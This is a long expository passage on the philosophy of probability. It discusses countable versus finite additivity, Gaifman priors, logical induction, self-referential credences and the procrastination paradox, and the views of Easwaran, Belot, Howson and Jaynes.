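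In Dubins's original example, the coin can land tails and the screen will still show a number. Here, if the bell rings at a standard time, the axioms imply that H is true, so learning the time always moves the agent towards the truth. Its mistake was to doubt H. A prior that satisfied the Gaifman condition would have given H probability 1 from the start. Uffink's intuition that a credence someone is certain to revise must already be wrong is correct for the bell, although it led to an absurd conclusion about the fair coin.

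The agent cannot correct the mistake by adding "c is a standard number" as an axiom. By compactness, any list of sentences that allows c to be arbitrarily large also allows it to be non-standard.

A bookmaker who knows that bells ring at standard times could profit from this agent as in Dubins's example, by buying a ticket on H and selling it back after the bell has rung. The logical induction criterion permits this because the profit is finite, but it does not permit the bookmaker to repeat the trick forever. Suppose an endless series of bells each has its own hypothesis Hₖ and the same kind of axioms, and the deductive process eventually outputs the time at which each bell rang. Every Hₖ is then a theorem, so the price of Hₖ on day k must tend to $1. The agent learns from experience to price these hypotheses as if the bells will ring at standard times, without an axiom to that effect.

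### Priors that satisfy the condition

Hutter and colleagues want an agent that can become certain of a generalization by observing its instances, and so they keep the Gaifman condition. If an agent has learned that 0, 1, …, n all have F, its credence that every number has F is

P(every number has F) / P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)).

Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards the numerator as n grows, so the credence tends to 1 if the numerator is positive. Without the condition, the numerator might be 0.3 while the denominator falls towards 0.4. The agent's credence would then never exceed 0.75, however many instances it saw.

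Hutter and colleagues also construct a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition, using only interpretations in which every true claim of the form "something has F" has a named example. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one such interpretation, pick an interpretation for each sentence, and give the ith interpretation weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights add up to 1, and every sentence on the list has positive probability. They prove that an agent can confirm every generalization that is true in some interpretation of this kind if and only if its prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives every sentence on the list positive probability.

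An agent with such a prior must rule out some logically consistent claims. If it is certain of Peano arithmetic, for example, it must give probability 0 to "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1", although the axioms do not refute this claim. No later evidence could raise that probability. This is harmless if the numbers in question are the standard ones, because the claim is false of them as long as Peano arithmetic is consistent.

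The serious problem is computation, because the construction requires knowing which sentences are true in a suitable interpretation and gives no procedure for finding out. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that the prior has no computable approximation. No algorithm can produce guesses that converge to its probabilities, even if it can revise them forever. Garrabrant and colleagues also report that the same obstacle affects any ideal set of beliefs that avoids unproved certainties, learns generalizations from their instances and is coherent in even a very weak sense.

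For an agent that runs on a computer, this is a strong reason to prefer logical induction. Its failure leaves the agent uncertain of some true generalizations and exposes it to finite losses, but no program can even approach the alternative. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a computable prior by no longer requiring the agent to be certain of every theorem. One could require only that the agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and "A implies B". They leave open whether an agent with such a prior could learn logical facts in any useful sense.

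## An agent that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities

An agent whose language has a symbol for its own probability function can form beliefs about its own beliefs. Perfect knowledge of its own credences, which one would expect of an ideal agent, leads to a contradiction. Slightly weaker self-knowledge forces the agent to violate countable additivity, even if it isn't trying to treat infinitely many hypotheses alike.

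### Almost exact self-knowledge

A language that could define truth for its own sentences would contain the liar sentence "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly if it is not. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a substitute for truth that avoids this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their conclusion that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

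The result had a practical motivation. A consistent mathematical theory can prove the soundness only of weaker theories. An AI system that had to prove its successors' reasoning sound before approving them would therefore have to give each one a weaker theory than the last. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents the result as a possible way around this obstacle, though not yet a solution.

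Call an agent's credences P coherent if they are finitely additive and give probability 1 to everything that follows from the agent's axioms. The reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent with credence 0.7 in rain must be certain that this credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on. It need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7. (Van Fraassen's Reflection is a different principle, which links present credences to future ones.)

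Yudkowsky uses a sentence W, "my probability for W is less than 0.3", to show why the principle doesn't give the agent exact knowledge of its own probabilities. If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and hence of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) is exactly 0.3. An agent that knew this exactly would reject W, but the principle allows it to have credence 0.3 that P(W) is a tiny bit below 0.3.

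### Why such an agent exists

The existence proof looks for credences that describe themselves correctly:

1. Consider all coherent assignments of probabilities to the sentences of the language. Any mixture of two coherent assignments is coherent, and so is any limit of them. They form a convex and compact set.
2. For each assignment P, list all the true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b". Link P to every coherent assignment Q that is certain of the whole list. There is always at least one. To find it, interpret the probability symbol as P, and let Q give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true and 0 to the rest.
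3. The links survive limits. Suppose P₁, P₂, … approach P, and assignments Q₁, Q₂, … linked to them approach Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₖ(φ) < b for all large k. Each of those Qₖ is certain of this, so Q is too.
4. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem now implies that some P is linked to itself. This P satisfies the reflection principle.

Step 3 needs the strict inequalities. If the list also included statements such as "P(φ) ≤ 0.3", the step would fail when Pₖ(φ) = 0.3 + 1/k, because the statement is true of the limit but not of any Pₖ. The proof gives no method for computing P.

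### A sentence about its own probability

Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence G that means "my probability for G is less than 1". The axioms prove that G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P(G) < 1, which is equivalent to G. So P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore P(G) = 1.
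2. Because G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", the agent is certain that its probability for G is below 1.
3. For every positive integer n, the number 1 lies strictly between 1 − 1/n and 2. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that its probability for G is above 1 − 1/n.

Let N be the smallest positive integer n for which P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n. Such a number exists if P(G) is below 1, so the agent is certain that N exists. But by step 3, it gives "N = n" probability 0 for every n. At least for single tickets, these are the credences one would have in a fair lottery on the integers. The agent only had to know its own credences to within any margin of error, however small, to end up with them, and did not have to assume that the values of N are equally likely.

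The Gaifman condition fails as badly as it can for G, because "some n has P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n" has probability 1 while, for every N, "some n ≤ N has P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n" has probability 0. The failure can be smaller for W. The agent has credence 0.3 that P(W) < 0.3, but for every n it has credence 0 that P(W) ≤ 0.3 − 1/n.

Admitting non-standard numbers can restore countable additivity here, as it can for the agent that reasons about arithmetic. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves a theorem, credited to Benya Fallenstein, about standard theories, in which the numbers are the ordinary ones and the agent's probabilities are ordinary real numbers. If a coherent P satisfies the reflection principle, the corresponding countably additive prior on complete theories gives the standard theories a total probability of 0. This is because the agent is certain that its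 probability for G is below 1 and also above 1 − 1/n for every n, and no ordinary number is. The post then constructs a prior on the standard theories alone that still satisfies a version of the principle but is only finitely additive. So the agent must either give up countable additivity or be certain that its probability for G is a non-standard number.

### Certain of a falsehood

The agent is wrong about G, because assigning G probability 1 makes G false, whereas in the integer lottery it need not be wrong about anything. A bookmaker could sell the agent a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if G is true, and keep the money with a single bet rather than an infinite series. The only reason this is not a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense is that the axioms do not refute G.

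In *Self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) discusses a similar sentence and suggests that an agent should not bet with its credences in such a case. That seems right for G, since the credence that sets the ticket's price also determines whether the ticket pays. But it weakens the link between credences and betting prices that de Finetti's argument for finite additivity depends on.

Another response is that exactness doesn't matter. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one reply compares the principle to programming, where one should not rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. This is a good defence of the agent's beliefs about the size of its credences, because those beliefs are never wrong by any measurable amount. It does not help with G, because an error smaller than any 1/n about the credence becomes a complete error about G.

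*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent agent that satisfies the reflection principle must also give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle. If "coherent" includes certainty about theorems, G provides a short argument for this. Step 1 above derives P(G) = 1 from these two properties, and the agent can follow that derivation, so it knows that if it has both properties, G is false. But it gives "G is false" probability 0, so it must also give probability 0 to having both properties.

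The same discussion gives another example, involving a choice. Let H be "my probability for H is less than 0.1", so that P(H) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if H is false and nothing if it is true, while option B pays 5. Option A seems to be worth 9. But suppose each option is evaluated by the agent's credences conditional on choosing that option, and the agent is certain that it will choose B. Its probability for choosing A is then 0, and it knows only that this probability is below every 1/n. The reflection principle does not constrain a ratio of two probabilities that are both 0, so the agent can consistently believe that P("H and A")/P("A") is above 1/2. This belief makes A look worse than B, so the agent does choose B.

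### Procrastination

Suppose an agent wants to press a button at some time and does not care when. Each day, it presses unless it is certain that it will press on a later day. Yudkowsky wrote a report on this problem, the procrastination paradox, which MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists. Fallenstein studied it in Christiano's logic, where the reflection principle leads the agent to wait forever. Let Bᵢ be the claim that the agent presses on day i or later, and suppose that its credences P stay fixed:

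1. Suppose P(Bᵢ) < 1 for some day i. Since Bᵢ₊₁ implies Bᵢ, P(Bᵢ₊₁) is also below 1.
2. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P(Bᵢ₊₁) < 1. It is therefore certain that it presses on day i, which makes P(Bᵢ) equal to 1 and contradicts step 1.
3. So P(Bᵢ) = 1 for every i. On every day, the agent is certain that it will press later, and it never presses.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a parallel proof for agents that consult a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle must give probability 1 to the button being pressed eventually, but it can consistently give probability 0 to each agent pressing it. The probabilities have the same structure as in the fair lottery, with each day corresponding to a ticket.

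The paradox does not depend on certainty. If the agent presses only when its credence in a later press is below 0.999, the same argument shows that its credence is at least 0.999 every day, so it still never presses. A deadline would solve the problem, because on the last day the agent would know that there will be no later press, and so it would press. One commenter on the post therefore traces the paradox to an endless chain of trust, and another finds it hard to blame a reasoning system for failing on an infinite problem.

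This has some force, since Eve and Fred also fail in infinite problems without any false beliefs. But the procrastinating agent relies every day on a false belief about its own future. Fallenstein suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions have little effect on utility. With discounting, for example, pressing today is worth more than being certain to press tomorrow, so the agent presses at once. The drawback is the usual one for discounting, that the distant future counts for little. A commenter on the post asked whether anyone would consider a wonderful civilization that lasts for some finite time almost as good as one that lasts forever.

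### Truth and type-free probability

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb had found a similar conflict with a truth predicate in place of a probability symbol. His rule requires an agent's credence in a sentence to equal its credence that the sentence is true. In 2008 he showed that this rule is consistent, even for a language that contains its own truth predicate, if credences need only be finitely additive.

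Vann McGee devised a sentence that shows what goes wrong under countable additivity. Let M be the sentence "for some n ≥ 1, putting 'it is true that' n times in front of M gives a falsehood". Suppose the agent is also certain that exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, and that a generalization is true exactly if all its instances are.

The negation of M is the claim that "it is true that M", "it is true that it is true that M" and so on all hold. If M were false, the first of these would hold, so M would also be true. The agent is therefore certain of M. By Leitgeb's rule it is also certain of each sentence in the series, although M implies that at least one of them is false. For every n, it gives probability 0 to the first false sentence being at place n, just as N has probability 0 of being n in the case of G.

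In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2023) study probability functions that apply to sentences about those same functions. They compare having probability 1 with being true, using two principles from the theory of truth. For credences, Factivity means that whatever has probability 1 is true, and Necessitation means that whatever one can prove has probability 1. G makes the two principles inconsistent. If P(G) = 1, then by Factivity G is true, which means P(G) < 1, a contradiction. This proves that P(G) < 1, which is G itself, so by Necessitation P(G) = 1. Giving up Factivity is the natural choice for a theory of belief, since people can be certain of something false, and Christiano's agent gives it up.

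Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* instead drops the assumption that every sentence has a definite probability. The theory may imply only that a problematic sentence has a probability from 0 to 1. This avoids certainty about a falsehood but gives no guidance to an agent that has to set a price for G.

### Prices that settle near the threshold

A logical inductor, a market whose prices for sentences no efficient trader can exploit, avoids the problem by assigning new credences every day. Let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of χₙ is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. Otherwise, traders could profit by buying shares sure to pay $1 when the price stayed well below 80 cents, or by selling shares sure to pay nothing when it stayed well above. Since their orders must vary continuously with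 the price, they stop trading at some price extremely close to 80 cents. To any efficient trader, the price looks about 80% likely to be just below 80 cents and 20% likely to be at or above it.

For this to work, the inductor's knowledge of its own prices has to be slightly imprecise. If it could tell exactly whether today's price for χₙ was below 80 cents, it would have to set that price near $1 or $0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor can eventually tell with near certainty whether a price lies between two bounds, as long as the price is not within a small margin of either bound. The margin and the remaining doubt both shrink to 0 over time, but there is no guarantee for prices within the margin.

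*Logical Induction* also proves an approximate version of van Fraassen's Reflection, in which the condition on the later price is again only approximate. Exact Reflection fails for a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on some later day is below 50 cents. The inductor gives this sentence a probability near 0 given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 1/2 given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

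Their theorem on such sentences covers thresholds strictly between $0 and $1. The counterpart of G is the sentence Gₙ, "on day n, the price of Gₙ is below $1". The price of Gₙ on day n must tend to $1, because any share bought for less is sure to pay. The price can equal $1 on only finitely many days, because a trader could sell nothing on day n at prices up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, and gradually more above that, up to one share at $1. This trader loses at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n if Gₙ is true, so at most $1 in total, but gains $1 whenever the price is exactly $1.

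So from some day on, the price is always below $1, and every Gₙ is both true and almost certain. Christiano's agent was certain that 1 − P(G) was positive but smaller than every 1/n. The inductor's corresponding gap is an ordinary positive number that shrinks from day to day.

The inductor lacks certainty about its own credences on any particular day, and waiting for the prices to settle cannot restore it. Let G* be the sentence "the limiting price of G* is below $1". If that limit were $1, Peano arithmetic would prove G*, because a logical inductor never becomes certain in the limit of anything unproved. Assuming that what Peano arithmetic proves is true, G* would then be true and the limit would be below $1, which is a contradiction. So the limit is below $1, which makes G* true. The reflection principle would require the limiting credence in G* to be 1, so the limiting prices violate it.

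## Should an ideal agent's prior be countably additive?

Requiring countable additivity would rule out the fair lottery on the integers and every foregone conclusion in an experiment with countably many possible results. But Howson warns that an odd consequence is not enough reason to reject a theory, since mathematicians have accepted other counterintuitive ideas that proved useful. An argument that a merely finitely additive agent is irrational needs a principle that the agent ought to accept on other grounds.

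### Continuity as a rule for preferences

Savage's theory derives an agent's credences from its choices. An agent that prefers winning $100 if A occurs to winning $100 if B occurs considers A more probable than B. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, describes how to turn these comparisons into numbers. We divide the possibilities into n events that the agent considers equally probable, and find the largest number k of them that together are no more probable than A. The probability of A is the limit of k/n as n grows. Savage's axioms constrain how a comparison changes when one event is added to another, but they don't constrain infinite sequences of events, so they guarantee only finite additivity.

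Villegas's continuity postulate fills this gap. Besides its rule for growing sequences of events, it has one for shrinking sequences: if every event in the sequence is at least as probable as B, then so is the event that they all occur. Countable additivity follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that no outcome belongs to every event in the sequence, but that their probabilities all stay above some δ > 0.
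2. Savage's axioms let the agent divide the possibilities as finely as it likes, so there is an event B with a positive probability below δ.
3. Every event in the sequence is more probable than B. By the postulate, an impossible event is then at least as probable as B, which is a contradiction.

The probabilities in every such sequence must therefore tend to 0, which for a finitely additive prior is equivalent to countable additivity. Villegas's theorem excludes atoms, which are possibilities that the agent cannot divide into less probable parts. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie 2019) allows them in some cases, for instance when some event without atoms is at least as likely as its complement.

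The postulate looks reasonable, but it probably wouldn't persuade someone who accepts the fair lottery. For every n, an agent with a uniform prior prefers a ticket that pays $100 if the number drawn is above n to one that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row. No number is above every n, so in the limit the first ticket is worthless and the preference reverses. Eve's preferences in Satan's Apple also jump at the limit, and it was hard to find anything wrong with them. A defender of the lottery can say that it is just as hard to find anything wrong with this jump.

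Savage hoped to simplify his theory with countable additivity, which he guessed would make his seventh postulate largely unnecessary. That postulate extends utilities to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Liu explains that countable additivity alone cannot replace it.

### A principle that stops at countable additivity

De Finetti's followers often object that arguments for countable additivity also seem to rule out the uniform distribution on an interval. Easwaran designed his arguments to meet this objection. His Dutch book uses the agent's surcharges to do so. His comparative principle is a simpler answer: no probability function gives every cell of a partition a higher probability than another function does.

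Suppose the probabilities of the cells of a countable partition sum to 1 − ε. Add ε/2 to the first, ε/4 to the second, ε/8 to the third, and so on. The new probabilities sum to 1 and every one of them is higher, so the original probabilities violate the principle. Easwaran points out that if the cells are rival scientific hypotheses, changing from the old probabilities to the new would confirm all of them at once. No prior can raise the probability of every cell in an uncountable partition, because no prior gives positive probability to more than countably many cells. The uniform distribution on an interval therefore satisfies the principle.

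This construction also helps explain why, as Stewart and Nielsen proved, the principle is equivalent to disintegrability in a countable partition with positive cells. Both properties hold exactly when the cells' probabilities sum to 1. If the sum is lower, the construction violates the principle, and the weighted average of the conditional probabilities of an event that is certain to occur is below 1. If the sum is 1, no other prior can give every cell a higher probability, and the total probability of the cells beyond the first n tends to 0, so the weighted average of any event's conditional probabilities equals its probability.

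Conglomerability is weaker, as a variant of Dubins's example shows. A hidden fair coin decides which of two lotteries produces the number on the screen:

| Number shown | Probability after heads | Probability after tails | Credence in heads after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/40 | 5/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 7/144 | 9/16 |

In general, the number n raises the agent's credence in heads to 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ. After tails, the probabilities of the individual numbers sum to only about 0.26, so the second lottery is finitely but not countably additive. Conglomerability still holds in this partition. The conditional probabilities of heads get arbitrarily close to 1/2, so any lower bound on them is at most the prior of 1/2, and Stewart and Nielsen check that conglomerability holds for other events too. But the agent is certain that its credence in heads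 will rise, and its expected credence after learning the number is about 0.68. Someone who objects to foregone conclusions should therefore want disintegrability, which is a reason to prefer Easwaran's principle to conglomerability.

The theorem does weaken his argument in another respect. Obeying the principle in every partition is equivalent to being conglomerable in every countable partition, and to being countably additive. If the requirement is stated in terms of conglomerability, he again has to explain why it should stop at countable partitions. The comparative principle avoids this question only because almost every cell of an uncountable partition has probability 0, and 0 is not less than 0. Gretel's credence about where her dart landed can still change in a direction she foresees.

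Seidenfeld and colleagues add that how far the principle extends depends on which events have probabilities. Stanisław Ulam proved in 1930 that no countably additive prior on all subsets of a set of the smallest uncountable size gives every point probability 0. If all those subsets have probabilities, a countably additive prior must assign all its probability to countably many points, which makes it completely additive. Easwaran can reply that an agent needs credences only in more regular sets, but then his conclusion depends partly on that restriction.

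### Why only countable partitions?

Arguing for countable additivity directly from conglomerability runs into the same difficulty. Foregone conclusions and sure losses from called-off bets look equally bad whether a question has countably or uncountably many answers. But countable additivity did not protect Gretel from them, and the theorem for larger infinities shows that her case is not unusual. Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities would protect her, but they lead to the Borel paradox.

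A better argument for stopping at countable additivity is based on what agents can learn and does not depend on intuitions about lotteries. If all evidence arrives as finite strings of symbols, it is enough for an agent's prior to be conglomerable in every countable partition. The argument applies to agents whose records have no maximum length.

### Converging to the truth

Bayesians often answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that evidence will eventually overwhelm them. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, agents with different priors come to agree once they share enough evidence. Neth notes that many of these theorems require countable additivity. One of them concerns a hypothesis whose truth depends only on an infinite sequence of data. A countably additive agent that sees the data one by one is certain that its credence in the hypothesis will tend to 1 if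 the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

A merely finitely additive agent can be certain that its credence in a hypothesis will never converge to the truth. Suppose it has credence 1/2 that a coin is fair forever, and credence 1/2 that the coin is fair up to toss N and lands heads every time after that, where N has a uniform prior on the positive integers. Let H be the hypothesis that, from some toss on, the coin always lands heads. Since N is above any given number with probability 1, every finite record of tosses is equally probable on both alternatives. The agent's credence in H therefore stays at exactly 1/2, whatever tosses it observes. A countably additive agent cannot have this prior, because if it gives every finite record the same probability as it would have for a fair coin, it must give H probability 0.

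De Finetti thought that finite additivity supports strong enough versions of the limit theorems. This is true for any fixed number of observations. For a fair coin, finite additivity is enough to prove that the share of heads has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of leaving the range from 49% to 51% between toss 100,000 and toss M, however large M is. Countable additivity lets one replace "between toss 100,000 and toss M" with "at any time after toss 100,000". An agent that is certain the coin will switch at a uniformly random toss accepts all the finite statements, but is also certain that the share of heads will leave the range, because it will tend to 100%. If the agent will only ever see a trillion tosses, though, it loses nothing by this.

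Howson thinks that citing the convergence theorems in favour of countable additivity begs the question, since they show only that the agent itself is certain of converging to the truth. The philosopher Gordon Belot went further in 2013 and argued that this certainty is a form of arrogance. In an example that illustrates his point, the hypothesis is that a sequence of digits contains only finitely many 1s. An agent has credence 1/2 that the digits are tosses of a fair coin forever. It gives the remaining 1/2 to their being fair tosses up to place M and 0s from then on, where M equals m with probability 1/2ᵐ. This prior is countably additive.

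If a 1 at place n is followed by n + 10 zeros, the agent's credence in the hypothesis is above 0.999. Another 1 then brings it below 1/4,000. If the 1s come at places 1, 13, 37, 85 and so on, the credence swings between these extremes forever, although the hypothesis is false. Whatever the first digits are, the later ones could follow a similar pattern.

In topology, a set of sequences counts as typical if it contains every sequence that meets some countable list of conditions, where any opening can be continued in a way that guarantees a given condition on the list. For every k, "the credence swings at least k times" is such a condition. So the set of sequences on which the agent fails to converge is typical, yet the agent gives it probability 0. Belot concluded that Bayesianism does not allow reasonable doubt about one's own methods.

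Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's argument assumes countable additivity. Without it, a Bayesian can give positive probability to failing to converge, as the agent with the switching coin does. On this view, an agent is humbler if the convergence theorem does not apply to it.

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, including Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, instead rejected Belot's standard in 2018. Whatever the first digits are, a long enough run of 1s will bring the share of 1s above 99%, and a long enough run of 0s will then bring it below 1%. Sequences in which the share never settles are therefore typical too. An agent that treated typical sets as probable would have to hold extreme opinions about long-run frequencies before seeing any data. Cisewski and colleagues propose judging modesty by whether rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can settle disputes.

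The objection to the topological standard seems right, and without that standard there is less reason to want Elga's solution. The humility his solution permits can also be unhelpful. The agent with the switching coin doubts that it will find the truth because it has arranged its credences so that no evidence bears on the question.

### Howson's defence of de Finetti, and his second thoughts

Howson (2008), in *De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, traces de Finetti's rejection of countable additivity to his view of the role of consistency rules, which he often called logical in nature. Logic excludes combinations of claims that cannot all be true, but leaves open which of the remaining combinations to believe. Countable additivity is not neutral in this way, because it forbids a uniform distribution over the integers and so requires the agent to treat some integers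 as more probable than others.

The comparison with logic also helps explain why de Finetti considered only finite sets of bets. In ordinary logic, where every sentence is finite, a conclusion that follows from infinitely many premises also follows from finitely many of them. Finite additivity is therefore enough to ensure that if the premises are certain, so is the conclusion. De Finetti knew that a sum of fair bets need not be fair to someone who dislikes risk. He accepted the assumption that such sums are fair as an approximation, because his argument for the finite rules needs at most three small bets at a time. He thought that extending this assumption to infinitely many bets assumed what was to be proved.

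In his last paper on the subject, published in 2024 after his death, Howson no longer thought that finite additivity was enough. He added his rule that if each of countably many claims is certain, their conjunction must be certain too. Mathematicians constantly use claims that combine infinitely many others, such as "the share of heads tends to 1/2", and well-developed logics allow a conclusion to depend on all of infinitely many premises. Howson thought it arbitrary that certainty in the premises should fail to carry over to such conclusions. His rule is the weakest that ensures it does, and he left open whether to also require countable additivity.

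Adopting only his rule is hard to justify, because an agent that obeys it can still know in advance that it will become almost certain of heads. So if Dubins's example is a reason to adopt the rule, there is a similar reason to adopt a stronger one.

### What happens to uniform and improper priors

A drawback of countable additivity is that it rules out a uniform prior over a countable infinity of hypotheses. Liu doubts that a uniform prior is as neutral as it sounds. He compares 1729 with 2^77,232,917 − 1, which has 23,249,425 digits and was the largest known prime when he wrote. Before its discovery, hardly any process for picking a number could have been as likely to produce it as to produce 1729. An agent with a uniform prior considers the two equally likely, which is a substantial opinion about how numbers get picked.

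The axiom also rules out improper priors as credences, but an agent can keep most of their practical benefits. For example, if hypothesis n gives the data probability 1/2ⁿ, a uniform prior on the first 30 hypotheses leads to the same posterior as equal weights on all infinitely many, to within one part in a billion. The agent must remember that it is using a cut-off, because data near the cut-off can support the opposite conclusion, as a very high particle count did for the detector with an unknown rate.

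Finitely additive priors are a poor replacement for improper ones. *What is the plausibility of probability?* notes that an improper prior contains more information than a finitely additive one. For example, the weights 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 2, 3, … lead to different posteriors, but a finitely additive prior corresponding to either gives every integer probability 0. To recover the difference, the agent has to specify conditional probabilities separately.

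### How idealized is the agent?

Defenders of finite additivity often say that nobody can make infinitely many bets. Liu considers this a double standard, because the same theories assume an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If a theorist allows the agent to draw infinitely many conclusions, they should not reject infinitely many bets as unrealistic.

He proposes that theorists should idealize only in ways they can make sense of, a limit he calls conceptual realism. Logical omniscience meets this condition because we understand what it is to draw one conclusion and can imagine an agent that never tires of drawing them. Credences about sets too irregular to have a length fail it, because nobody has an intuitive grasp of what it would be to bet on sets that allow one to cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Savage's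 wish to give every set a probability is therefore a weak reason to give up countable additivity, and Savage himself conceded that his theory would work with a smaller collection of events.

Liu advises presupposing countable additivity and weakening it when a problem calls for that. His test also seems to count against a uniform prior on all sets of integers, since nobody can write one down. But the test does not favour infinite additivity everywhere. The Gaifman condition, the counterpart of countable additivity for arithmetic, requires certainty about every arithmetical truth, which no algorithm can even approach. That is a good reason to weaken the condition for an agent that has to calculate.

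### Jaynes's finite limits

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that the dispute came from a misuse of infinity. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), he allowed infinite sets only as limits of specified finite ones. He held that one should do the calculation for a finite set and let the set grow only after reaching an answer. A uniform prior on the integers from 1 to N shows why the order matters. The probabilities sum to 1 for every N, so the limit of the sums is 1. But each probability tends to 0 as N grows, so the sum of the limits is 0.

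Take the regrouping of the integers in which each odd number m shares a cell with 2m, 4m, 8m and so on, so that "odd" can have probability 0 in every cell. With only 16 tickets, the cells are

{1, 2, 4, 8, 16}, {3, 6, 12}, {5, 10}, {7, 14}, {9}, {11}, {13}, {15}.

The conditional probabilities of "odd" are 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their average, weighted by cell size, is 1/2.

As the number of tickets grows, each cell keeps gaining members, and the probability of "odd" in it tends to 0. But the added tickets also keep creating new small cells. When the number of tickets is a large power of 2, a quarter of them are alone in their cells, and 11/16 are in cells with at most three members. The paradox arises from taking the limit in each cell separately and ignoring that the drawn number is usually in a small cell. Jaynes's policy removes the conflict by forbidding that step.

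The answer does depend on the finite sets one starts from. If we take the first 100 cells and the first 100 members of each, only 100 of these 10,000 tickets are odd, so "odd" has probability 1/100 both overall and in every cell. With larger squares of the same kind, this probability tends to 0. Both procedures are consistent and eventually include every integer, but one leads to 1/2 and the other to 0. Jaynes would say that the problem is not well posed until someone specifies the procedure.

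This is sensible when the infinite set is a convenient approximation, as when a physicist treats a very long crystal as endless. Jaynes, like Richard Cox, sought to derive probability from rules for consistent reasoning rather than from bets, and both probably saw countable additivity as a side issue. Terenin and Draper (2015) have since extended the Cox-Jaynes derivation to include countable additivity.

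An agent that believes the world really is infinite gets less help. It may want to know how likely a random inhabitant is to be happy, but no actual procedure built up the population from finite pieces. Counting household by household and counting team by team both treat the population as a limit of finite populations, yet they give different answers. The agent could decline to assign a credence, but it may still have to choose between policies that affect everyone.

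Finite versions can also leave out the feature that matters. If Satan offers Eve only n pieces of apple, she should take them all, since she can never take infinitely many. As n grows, her best plan approaches taking every piece, and its value approaches 1. But if he offers infinitely many pieces, taking every piece is worth −9.
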